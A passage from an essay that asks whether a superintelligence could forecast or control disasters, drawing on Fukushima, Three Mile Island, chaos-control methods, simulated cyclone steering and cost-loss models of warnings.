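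Earlier results were more encouraging. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes a study that used ocean sediments to give an "excellent prediction" of a shift to a colder climate about 34 million years ago. But the researchers already knew the shift had happened, so the study doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that the climate may be changing too fast for the method to work. A system can tip before it reaches the usual threshold if conditions change faster than it can adjust. Slower recovery also doesn't show what state the system will end up in. The AMOC might collapse only partly, and simulations of Greenland's ice sheet include states in which only the north or only the south has melted. Lohmann contrasts tipping points with earthquakes, which happen often enough for researchers to test their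 methods on past events.

A superintelligence might build a much better ocean model and learn from it which measurements matter most, but it couldn't go back and measure the deep Atlantic in 1900. It might show convincingly that a collapse was possible, and at roughly what level of warming, long before it could give a useful date.

### Fukushima and the artificial nuclear scientist

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The plant lost the electricity it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Less than two weeks later, the Kurzweil Library's *Could AGI prevent future nuclear disasters?* (2011) reported AI researcher Ben Goertzel's argument that an "artificial nuclear scientist" would have had time to simulate how Japan's reactors would behave in large earthquakes and tidal waves. He argued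 that the simulations would very likely have led to better designs and prevented the accident.

Goertzel was describing failure analysis, not claiming that AI would have predicted the earthquake, so the limits on earthquake prediction don't count against him. His claim depends on whether people lacked the analysis and whether they would have acted on it.

Official inquiries into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster showed that the government and the plant's operator, TEPCO, already had much of the information needed to foresee it. In 2002, a Japanese government body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-eastern coast. In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres, and the four most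 exposed reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The wave that came in 2011 reached about 14 to 15 metres.

TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the 2008 figure. They asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it and built no new defences while they waited. The company gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that water above ground level could cut off all power to the plant.

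The most useful changes were simple. Scientific American's *The Robots Who Could Have Saved Fukushima Are Coming*, a blog post that draws on a timeline in IEEE Spectrum, identifies two: keeping generators out of basements that might flood, and storing spares nearby so that trucks don't have to bring them hundreds of kilometres along ruined roads.

Events at the plant support the first of these. Only one of its 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. It was air-cooled, so it didn't need the wrecked seawater pumps, and it stood on higher ground near reactors 5 and 6. Workers used it to keep both reactors under control. The comparison is imperfect because those two had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake and gave off much less heat. Two other air-cooled generators also survived, but water had flooded the switchboards connecting them to their reactors. A better design would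 have needed dry switchboards and batteries as well as dry generators, and a way to replace the seawater pumps.

A sea wall might not have prevented the accident. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court rejected a claim that the state was liable for failing to make TEPCO act. It reasoned that a wall designed for the wave in the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was larger and flooded the site from a different side. Watertight rooms and a generator on a hill would have depended much less on predicting the wave accurately.

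Goertzel's claim is therefore partly right. Simulations could reveal the danger, and better designs existed. But TEPCO had already had the crucial estimate for almost three years, and another estimate from an adviser might have met the same response. Cheaper and more convincing simulations might have persuaded its managers sooner, and a system with authority over the budget could have ordered the work itself.

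### The path a risk study left out

Engineers had tried to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents long before Fukushima. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 pioneered probabilistic risk assessment for reactors. In this method, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and follow each one through the safety systems that should respond. At each step, they estimate the chance that the system fails. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage gives the total risk.

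*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online review by Jonah, reports that WASH-1400 predicted one core-damage accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. According to the review, reactors had accumulated only about 500 years of operation by March 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident by then was about 2.5%. Readers of the review counted 1,000 to 1,500 reactor-years worldwide, which would raise the chance to between 5% and 7%. One early accident is therefore a reason to doubt the estimate, but doesn't refute it. WASH-1400 also hadn't analysed the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island.

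The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Steam forming in the system raised the reading on a water-level gauge, and the operators concluded that there was too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

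WASH-1400 covered leaks, stuck valves and operator mistakes. It mostly left out operators who turn off a working safety system because their instruments have misled them. Analysts of the time usually included the chance that an operator would fail to do something necessary, rather than the chance that a well-meaning operator would do something harmful.

Leaving out one path to disaster can make the total far too low, however carefully the analysts estimate the others. Suppose the listed paths add up to a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year, and one missing path has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The real risk is then about 1 in 950, or 21 times the estimate. Assuming that failures are independent can cause errors just as large. If two generators each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If they share a basement, one flood can disable both, so the real chance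 can be much higher.

A more intelligent system could probably have foreseen how the accident at Three Mile Island might happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that the same thing could happen elsewhere with worse results, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A system that read every incident report and checked it against every similar plant would have had a good chance of recognising the risk there.

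### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as his leading example of a "normal accident", one that is bound to happen eventually, even if rarely, because of how a system is built. The parts of such a system can interact in ways its designers didn't expect. The system is also tightly coupled, which means that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves people little time to work out what is wrong. Extra safety devices don't always help, since each one adds parts that can interact with the others.

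The number of possible interactions grows quickly. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components, and the number of groups of three is

(1,000 × 999 × 998)/6 = 166,167,000.

If a computer takes one second to simulate the failure of each group of three components in a system of 1,000, it needs more than five years to simulate them all, but 1,000 computers need only two days. Groups of four would take the same 1,000 computers about 16 months. The order and timing of the failures also matter, so the true number of cases is much larger. Greater intelligence would help more with this obstacle than with any other, because a superintelligence could work out which components affect each other and skip most of the remaining cases.

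The search covers only the interactions in the model. Water in a basement can disable both a generator and a switchboard even if no wire connects them, and an analyst who lists only the wires will miss this. A superintelligence would probably think of more such connections than people do, but no one could prove that its list was complete. It could also ask for an inspection of the building, which may differ from the drawings.

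Perrow didn't think every disaster needs such an unusual explanation. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he describes Fukushima as commonplace, even prosaic. Companies often have economic reasons not to try very hard to be safe, and even good regulation can't rule out catastrophe. He therefore asks whether some industrial systems could do so much harm that they should not exist. A superintelligence that was very good at finding faults would weaken his argument where the problem is unexpected interactions, but not where managers know about a fault and don't fix it.

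John Downer, another sociologist, identified a different problem, the "epistemic accident", which happens because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died. In a test, Boeing had pressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times without the skin cracking, and the aircraft had made fewer than 90,000 flights. Boeing's engineers also expected any tear to stop at a reinforcing strip and let the air out safely.

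But the test section was new. On the real aircraft, years of salty air had weakened the glue in the joints, and many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets. When the cracks joined, the tear ran past the strips.

This accident came from a difference between the test and real use, rather than from a complicated interaction between many parts. Every test has such differences, because engineers have to decide which ones matter. Downer argues that some of those decisions will be wrong however careful the engineers are. Whether this mistake was reasonable is open to dispute, because American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage, and the authorities had already ordered some inspections of the joints.

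Greater intelligence would help with some epistemic accidents. A superintelligence might have noticed that new glue and old glue behave differently, and suggested cutting up a few worn-out aircraft to look for cracks. But it couldn't have learned how the joints were ageing just by thinking about new ones. If a material hasn't yet been in service for 20 years, some of the evidence about how it ages doesn't exist, and accelerated tests can only approximate it. Once an accident reveals a false belief about a design, engineers can fix every similar aircraft, so Downer expects such accidents to be more common in new technologies than in those with long service records.

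## Can something unpredictable still be controlled?

A person can balance a broomstick on an open palm for minutes by moving their hand whenever it starts to tip, without knowing which way it will lean ten seconds from now. The most serious objection to the argument from chaos is that it treats the forecaster as someone who can only watch. Anyone who can keep correcting a process only needs to predict what it will do before the next correction. A superintelligence might therefore prevent some disasters that it couldn't forecast.

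Heninger calculated that nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond 12 bounces, but critics objected that a player may still be able to control the ball. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the disks where its motion is chaotic. One critic argues that we therefore can't infer from the 12-bounce limit how well anyone can play. The critic also argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. For example, a player could make up for a poor forecast with very fast hands, or for slow hands with a strong magnet under the table.

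The critic is right about pinball. Heninger claimed that players who can't predict the ball can't plan a consistently good strategy, but the professional players he describes are a counterexample. However, they succeed by keeping the ball out of the chaotic region, and a coastal town can't avoid chaotic weather in the same way.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

The idea of controlling what we can't predict is older than the modern theory of chaos. People often quote John von Neumann, the mathematician who led an early computer project at Princeton, as saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces these words to a book by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave around 1950. Dyson words the remark differently in *Birds and Frogs*, so neither version is a reliable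 quotation.

Dyson also remembered the plan behind the remark. A computer would divide the atmosphere into stable and unstable regions. Aircraft carrying smoke generators would then warm or cool the air in the unstable regions, where a small push would have the greatest effect. They could stop a hurricane by cooling the right patch of air before that air began to rise. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. When he applied for money to run the first computer forecasts, he had listed weather modification as a possible result, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

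Dyson thought von Neumann's plan to control the weather failed because von Neumann didn't know about chaos. A small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable path to another that is just as unpredictable. This is a good objection to relying on a single push, but a controller can push repeatedly.

### How small nudges can hold a chaotic system steady

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how repeated nudges can work. A chaotic system typically has an infinite number of repeating patterns within its motion. All of them are unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and drifts off. The method has three steps:

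1. Choose a pattern that would be good to keep.
2. Wait until the system happens to come close to it.
3. Make a small change that puts the system back on course for the pattern, and repeat this whenever it starts to drift.

The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations, because it can learn from past measurements how the system behaves near the pattern.

A simple equation called the logistic map shows the arithmetic. Suppose that x is the size of an insect population in a greenhouse, as a fraction of the largest possible population, and that each year's population depends on the last:

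next x = r·x·(1 − x).

With r = 3.9, the population varies chaotically from year to year. If it were exactly x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436, it would stay constant, but this balance is unstable. If x is above x* by a small amount δ, then next year it is below by about 1.9δ, so the error nearly doubles each year.

The greenhouse keeper can change r slightly by adjusting the food. Near the balance, a change of Δr raises next year's population by x*·(1 − x*)·Δr, or 0.1907·Δr. To cancel the error, the keeper needs 0.1907·Δr = 1.9·δ, which gives

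Δr = 9.97·δ.

Suppose that the population wanders to 0.7460, so that δ is 0.0024. The keeper raises r by 0.024, or 0.6%, for one year.

| Year | Population without nudges | Population with nudges | Change to r that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7460 | 0.7460 | +0.0240 |
| 1 | 0.7390 | 0.7435 | −0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.7523 | 0.7436 | Almost none |
| 4 | 0.7743 | 0.7436 | Almost none |
| 6 | 0.8465 | 0.7436 | Almost none |
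| 7 | 0.5068 | 0.7436 | Almost none |

Suppose that every count of the insects is wrong by 0.0005. A keeper who only forecasts would lose track of the population after about ten years, when the error has grown about 600-fold. A keeper who nudges the population makes a fresh count each year, so each year's error is about 1.9 × 0.0005, or 0.001, and doesn't build up. This keeper can hold the population steady for a century using only one-year forecasts.

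However, the keeper may have to wait a long time before starting. If the keeper can change r by at most 0.05, a nudge can correct an error of only about 0.005, and the uncontrolled population comes that close to the balance perhaps once in a hundred years. Ott and colleagues' formula implies that halving the largest permitted nudge at least doubles the average wait. They also found that noise can occasionally push the system too far from the balance for a nudge to correct, and the wait then begins again.

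Delay also makes control harder. If each nudge takes effect five years after the count it relies on, the error of 0.0005 grows to 0.012, which is too large to correct. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapted the method for systems that change faster than a controller can respond, by calculating each nudge one or more cycles ahead. A slow controller therefore needs accurate forecasts, and chaos limits how far ahead those are possible.

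### From the laboratory to a fusion reactor

Researchers have controlled chaos in real systems, including lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart, according to the review *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000). The review also describes "targeting", which uses earlier nudges to bring a system close to the desired pattern and can shorten the wait for it to get there by orders of magnitude. But it called the control of patterns spread over space, as in turbulent flows, an open question, and a storm is a pattern of that kind.

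Fusion research provides a larger example of control without long forecasts. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. Engineers often stretch the plasma vertically to improve performance, but a stretched plasma tends to drift up or down and, without correction, can hit the wall within a fraction of a second. Sensors therefore track its position, and a computer adjusts the currents in the magnets thousands of times a second.

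The magnets hold the plasma as a whole in place while turbulence continues inside it, and the computer doesn't predict that turbulence. Operators still sometimes lose control, and the plasma then collapses within milliseconds. The machine also has big advantages that a weather controller would lack, because its magnets surround the plasma and are strong enough to move all of it.

### Why a butterfly can't steer a storm

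If a tiny disturbance can cause a storm, it seems that one could also prevent a storm, but the difficulty is choosing the right one. In the early stages of a forecast, a deliberate nudge and a measurement error of the same size and kind grow at about the same rate. If forecasters know the wind over a patch of sea to within 1 metre per second, changing it by 1 centimetre per second will alter next week's weather, but nobody can say how, because the uncertainty about the existing wind affects the forecast a hundred times more than the nudge does.

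A controller could get around this in two ways. It could measure the atmosphere so precisely that a small nudge stands out from the errors, which would let it act early and gently. But if Lorenz was right that the weather has a finite horizon, even this wouldn't let anyone choose the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Alternatively, the controller could make larger nudges later and keep correcting them. That requires less foresight but more equipment, which has to be near the storm.

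Nudges also can't produce every outcome. Ott and colleagues' method selects from patterns the system already contains and doesn't create very different ones. A weather controller might likewise steer a storm away from a city, if a hit and a miss were both likely enough to begin with, but it couldn't produce calm weather if the atmosphere was bound to produce a storm somewhere.

### Steering simulated storms

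In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the world's weather with a series of small, calculated disturbances. He and his colleagues tested the idea on simulated hurricanes by adapting a form of data assimilation, which normally finds the smallest change to a first estimate that makes a simulation fit the observations. They looked instead for the smallest change that would make the simulation end with a less harmful storm. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) cites a 2006 study that used this technique to move a simulated cyclone. Such steering could also do harm, since small changes in Hakim and Agrawal's simulations turned Hurricane Fiona towards the United States.

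These experiments gave the controller an unfair advantage, because it had exact information about what the storm would do if left alone. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced a fairer test, the control simulation experiment. One simulation stands in for the real world. The controller receives only imperfect measurements of it, makes its own forecasts, and applies its nudges to that simulation.

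One study started with Lorenz's 1963 model, whose state circles one of two "wings" for a while and then flips unpredictably to the other. The goal was to keep the state on one wing. The controller ran an ensemble of forecasts and looked for one that flipped and one that didn't. The difference between the two showed which way to nudge the state.

The engineer Yohei Sawada repeated the task in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) with a method that uses the whole ensemble. The method treats the desired future as if it had been observed and calculates the change to the present that would best fit it. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme* (2024) then applied this method to extreme values in Lorenz 96, the simple set of equations that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used to study the missing butterfly effect.

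Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) ran the first such test on a realistic storm model in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. They simulated a tropical cyclone on a grid of 5 km squares. Every hour for three days, the controller could dry the lowest layer of air anywhere within 500 km of the eye. They aimed to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, which would weaken the winds.

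The researchers ran the experiment six times, restricting the controller to fewer places each time. It weakened the storm in every run except the most restricted one. In the more restricted runs, the controller mostly dried the air about 250 km from the centre, upstream of the strongest thunderstorms. With less moisture, those thunderstorms released less heat, and the whole storm weakened. The controller derived this method from the forecasts, without any built-in knowledge of how cyclones work.

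The result is encouraging but shows less than it seems to. Sawada and colleagues ran each of the six settings once and leave the overall success rate to later work. The controller received measurements of wind, temperature and moisture every 10 km, with a wind error of only 0.1 metres per second, and no real cyclone is measured that closely. The same model also produced both the simulated world and the controller's forecasts, whereas a real controller's model would have flaws. Sawada and colleagues say they don't aim to show that cyclones are controllable.

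### How hard would the push have to be?

If a cyclone drops 2 cm of rain a day over a circle 500 km in radius, condensing that water releases about 450 trillion watts of heat. That is more than 100 times the world's average electricity generation, so nobody could overpower such a storm.

The nudges in Sawada and colleagues' simulation were far smaller. They estimate that each could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres and remove about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is almost 300,000 tonnes of water. Condensing that much vapour within an hour would release heat at a rate of about 200 billion watts. That is less than a two-thousandth of the storm's power, so chaos does allow a small intervention to affect a much more powerful storm, but it is still more than Japan's average electricity generation.

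It would be easier to stop the water from evaporating in the first place. Sawada and colleagues calculate that the required drying corresponds to cutting evaporation by 25–50%. Thin chemical films on water have cut evaporation by up to 50% under ideal conditions. Ten aircraft flying at 500 km per hour could cover 1,000 square kilometres in an hour if each treated a strip 200 metres wide. But they might have to move to a different patch the next hour, and nobody has shown that a film would survive in a stormy sea or be harmless to marine life.

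Hlywiak and Nolan (2022), whose work Sawada and colleagues cite, concluded that cooling the sea would be futile because crews would have to treat about 100,000 square kilometres. Cooling the top 50 metres of that area would involve 5,000 cubic kilometres of water.

Japan is nevertheless funding this kind of research through its Moonshot programme, which aims to control the weather by 2050 to reduce damage from extreme wind and rain. The programme funded Sawada and colleagues, who have so far controlled cyclones only in simulation.

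### What Stormfury showed about testing

The United States spent two decades trying to weaken real hurricanes. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft released silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. The researchers hoped this would freeze supercooled water (liquid below its normal freezing point), and that the heat from freezing would help a new, wider ring of cloud form, with weaker winds. Another aircraft measured a drop in the energy of the wind, and the government set up Project Stormfury the following year.

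Project Stormfury and its forerunner seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide on a total of eight days. On four of those days, the winds fell by 10–30%. But later observations showed that hurricanes often form a new outer ring and weaken without seeding, and that they contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to have much effect. Scientists could no longer tell whether seeding had weakened the storms or they would have weakened anyway.

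A rough calculation shows how difficult the test was. If a treatment cut a hurricane's peak wind by 10%, and forecasts of an untreated storm's wind were typically wrong by 20%, researchers would need about 63 treated and 63 untreated storms to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If a superintelligence halved the forecast error, they would need about 16 of each. Better prediction would therefore make control much easier to verify, even though control doesn't require long forecasts.

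### Who gets the storm instead?

In October 1947, American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was moving away from the coast. The storm turned back and struck near Savannah, Georgia, and some people blamed the experiment. Later analysis suggested that the storm had started to turn before the seeding. The managers of Project Stormfury, a later hurricane-seeding program, avoided similar disputes by choosing only hurricanes that were very unlikely to reach inhabited land within a day, which left them with few storms to test.

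A real attempt to protect people couldn't avoid the problem this way. Suppose a controller could divert a cyclone from a city of a million people to a stretch of coast where 50,000 live. Total harm would probably fall, but those 50,000 would face a storm that somebody had sent them. They might reasonably demand a say beforehand and compensation afterwards. If the two places were in different countries, no single government could decide the matter.

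Proving liability would be difficult. The people on the coast would have to show that the cyclone would otherwise have missed them, and the only evidence would be a forecast. That forecast would be uncertain, because storms that a small nudge can divert are also hard to predict. Weakening a storm is less contentious than moving it, but some farmers and reservoirs depend on the rain that cyclones bring.

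### Hazards that people can push, and hazards they can't

People already control some hazards whose details they can't predict. Ski patrols use explosives to set off small avalanches while the slopes are empty, because they can't tell when the snow would slide by itself. Reservoir operators adjust their gates as the water rises. Automatic controllers in chemical plants and reactors correct temperatures and pressures continuously. Such control depends on accurate readings. At Three Mile Island, misleading instruments led operators to cut back the cooling the reactor needed.

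Being able to trigger small earthquakes doesn't mean being able to prevent large ones. Around 1970, USGS scientists at an oil field in Rangely, Colorado, turned small earthquakes on and off by raising and lowering the pressure of the water underground. The same method might be used to relieve a dangerous fault through many small earthquakes. A magnitude 7 earthquake releases about as much energy as 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5. But under the Gutenberg–Richter law, about one in every hundred earthquakes that reach magnitude 5 also reaches magnitude 7. If the triggered earthquakes followed the same law, setting off 1,000 of them to prevent one magnitude 7 earthquake would be expected to cause about ten at least that large.

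| Hazard | What people could act on | How far they have got |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial processes | Valves, pumps and control rods | Routine, but depends on accurate sensors |
| River floods | Reservoirs and gates | Routine where a large enough reservoir exists |
| Snow avalanches | The snow itself, with explosives | Routine on slopes near ski areas and roads |
| Asteroids | Their speed, with a spacecraft | One successful test |
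| Tropical cyclones | Moisture near the sea surface | Simulations only |
| Earthquakes | Water pressure underground | Small earthquakes near wells; no safe method for a major fault |
| Volcanic eruptions | Nothing that would reliably stop rising magma | No plausible method |
| Tsunamis already under way | Nothing in the open ocean | No plausible method |
| Solar storms | Nothing between the Sun and the Earth | No plausible method |

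For the last three hazards, the obstacle is mainly force or access. A cloud of gas from the Sun can have a mass of a billion tonnes and move at 500 km per second. Its kinetic energy is about 1,000 times the electrical energy the world generates in a year. A superintelligence might invent a method nobody has thought of, but faster thinking wouldn't by itself supply the energy or put the equipment in place.

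## When is a warning worth as much as a safeguard?

People who can't control a hazard have to either get out of its way, which requires a timely warning, or build a safeguard that withstands it, such as a sea wall. A safeguard works without a warning, but a town pays for it even in years when nothing happens. Whether a very good forecaster could make safeguards unnecessary therefore depends partly on cost.

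### The cost-loss model

Forecast economics has a simple model for such questions, dating from the early twentieth century. The meteorologist Allan Murphy did much to develop it. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the standard version, in which someone faces a harmful event, such as ice on a road. Protecting against the event costs C, and if it happens without protection, it causes a loss L.

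Suppose an event has probability p, protecting against it costs C, and being unprotected when it happens costs L. Without a forecast, people can either always protect, which costs C every time, or never protect, which costs pL on average. With a perfect forecast, they protect only when the event is coming, so the average cost falls to pC. With a probabilistic forecast, they should protect whenever the forecast probability is higher than C/L. Richardson cites estimates that C/L is 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. By the second estimate, a road crew should go out whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%.

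Richardson's version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, add a part of the loss that no action can prevent. If acting on a warning saves a share a of the loss, a perfect forecast costs

p(C + (1 − a)L)

a year on average, where p is now the yearly chance of the event. The same approach works for a permanent safeguard. If it saves a share b of the loss and costs S a year, including construction spread over its lifetime, the average yearly cost is

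S + p(1 − b)L.

The safeguard is therefore cheaper than a perfect forecast whenever

S < p(C + (b − a)L).

### What a perfect forecast can't save

Suppose, using invented figures, that the river town has a 2% chance of a great flood each year (p = 0.02). The flood would cause $1,000 million of damage (L), and responding to a warning costs $20 million (C). An embankment would prevent 90% of the loss (b = 0.9).

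If most of the loss is houses, a warning might save only 30% of it. The embankment is then cheaper overall than perfect warnings if it costs less than $12.4 million a year, or $620 million over 50 years, ignoring interest. If most of the loss is people and things they can carry away, warnings might save 80%. The embankment is then cheaper only if it costs less than $2.4 million a year, or $120 million over 50 years.

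A perfect forecast is the best warning a superintelligence could give, but it can't protect anything people are unable to move. With such a forecast of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, people could have left the brittle buildings, but the buildings would still have collapsed.

The comparison can also favour warnings. If the council underestimates how high the water can get, the embankment might prevent only half the loss. Perfect warnings that prevent 80% would then be cheaper than even a free embankment, once the remaining losses are counted.

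Zhu and colleagues point out that some losses, such as loss of life, have no price, so these averages leave them out. Richardson notes that the basic model describes people who care only about their average expense. A town that a single flood could bankrupt might reasonably pay more for an embankment than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the forecasting service, although many towns can share that.

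### Misses and false alarms

Real forecasts miss some events and give warnings of others that don't happen. Suppose the town gets one forecast a year, which gives a warning before 90% of floods and also in 5% of the years without a flood. If warnings save 80% of the loss, the average yearly cost in millions of dollars has three parts:

- Floods with a warning: 0.02 × 0.9 × (20 + 200) = 3.96
- Floods without one: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.00
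- False alarms: 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98

The total is about 6.9, compared with 4.4 for a perfect forecast.

| The town's protection | Average yearly cost ($ million) | The embankment is cheaper if it costs less than ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 |
| Perfect warnings that save 30% of the loss | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| Imperfect warnings that save 80% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Perfect warnings that save 80% | 4.4 | 2.4 |

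In this example, the imperfect forecast provides 84% of the savings that a perfect one would. Making it perfect would save another $2.5 million a year. Raising the share of the loss that people can save from 30% to 80%, with perfect forecasts in both cases, would save $10 million a year. The town might therefore gain more from a superintelligence that designed a faster way to move people and goods than from one that improved the forecast.

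The result depends heavily on how often the town gets a forecast. If it got one every day with the same 5% false-alarm rate, it would respond to about 18 false alarms a year at a cost of $365 million, far more than the $20 million a year it would lose by ignoring the forecasts. To keep the cost of false alarms to about $1 million a year, a daily forecast could give only one false alarm for about every 7,300 flood-free days.

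Even with one forecast a year, about 73% of the town's warnings would be false alarms, because years without a flood are much more common than years with one. Hurricane forecasts have the same problem. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) calculated that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%.

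Many false alarms can be worth accepting to avoid a much larger loss, but people may stop responding. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600. The boy should therefore have raised the alarm whenever he thought there was at least a 10% chance of a wolf. But the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

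Roulston and Smith then assumed that the more certain forecasters are before they give a warning, the more people comply. In their simplest case, the share of people who comply equals the probability t at which forecasters give a warning, and every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. If acting costs very little, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

t(1 − t²).

The factor t is the share of people who respond, and 1 − t² is the share of events that come with a warning. Their product, t(1 − t²), is largest at a threshold of t = 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would give a threshold close to zero. Britain's severe weather service was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings at the time, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

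The 58% figure comes from an assumption about how people behave, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood. If they are broadly right, though, a more accurate forecaster would miss fewer events and, by giving fewer false alarms, make people more likely to respond to the next warning.

### Is there time to act?

A warning has to be accurate and give more lead time than the response takes, although a late one can still have some value. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) models a hurricane evacuation in which the loss rises steadily the later people start to leave, so a warning that gives them half the time they need still protects about half of what an early one would.

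Evacuating a coastal city takes so long that officials typically have to decide 48 to 72 hours before a storm arrives, when its track is still uncertain (Regnier, *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, 2020). In forecasts from 2007, the circle with a two-thirds chance of containing a hurricane's centre had a radius of about 330 km at 72 hours, 230 km at 48 hours and 130 km at 24 hours (Kim and Bickel). A city that cut its evacuation time from 72 hours to 48 would therefore have reduced this uncertainty by 31%. Getting the same benefit from better forecasting would have required a 72-hour forecast that was 31% more accurate.

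Meteorologists have done much better than that over a longer period. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that 72-hour forecasts of hurricane tracks had become more accurate than 24-hour forecasts were 40 years earlier. For a city that needs three days to evacuate, this improvement was worth at least as much as cutting two days off the evacuation.

Researchers disagree about which cuts in evacuation lead time help most. Regnier found that in some regions, every six hours cut from a lead time of 48 to 72 hours can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* found little benefit from cutting lead times longer than about 40 hours. In New Orleans, it found the largest gain from cutting the lead time from 24 hours to 18. Its findings come from a statistical model of how hurricanes move, while Regnier used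 the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018, which are probably a better guide to the choices officials face now.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor takes only seconds, because control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, so even the short warning from an earthquake alert can be enough. But just after shutdown the fuel still produces about 6–7% of its full heat, and a day later it produces around half a percent. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, which can boil away roughly 500 tonnes of water a day. This remaining heat melted the fuel in three reactors at Fukushima, even though they had shut down when the ground shook. A few days' warning would let operators shut a reactor down earlier, so that it needed less cooling when the hazard arrived, though it would still need some.

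It takes months to strengthen a building and decades to strengthen a whole city. If crews could strengthen 500 of California's 17,000 old concrete buildings a year, they would need 34 years to finish. No plausible earthquake prediction would give that much notice, so the owners would have to start long before anyone knew the date.

Greater intelligence could help meet the time condition by lengthening the warning, up to the predictability horizon, or by reducing the time needed to act, for example by finding a better way to route traffic out of a city. Faster action would help even where chaos prevents earlier warnings.

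### When short-range forecasts are enough

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, show that a forecaster who can see only two weeks ahead can still be useful to a town that has to plan for decades, if the town can revise its decisions. An earlier version, Millner and Heyen (2018), describes their model.

In each period, a decision-maker chooses a level X, which could be the amount of flood protection. The ideal level, θ, changes from period to period, and the decision-maker doesn't know it in advance. The cost in each period is

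½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)².

The first part is the cost of having the wrong level, and the second is the cost of changing it. A larger α makes changes more expensive. Because the change is squared, raising X by four units at once costs 8α, while raising it by one unit in each of four periods costs only 2α. This favours long-range forecasts, which let the decision-maker start early and move gradually. In every period, the decision-maker gets new forecasts for all future periods. Millner and Heyen can vary forecast accuracy separately for each lead time.

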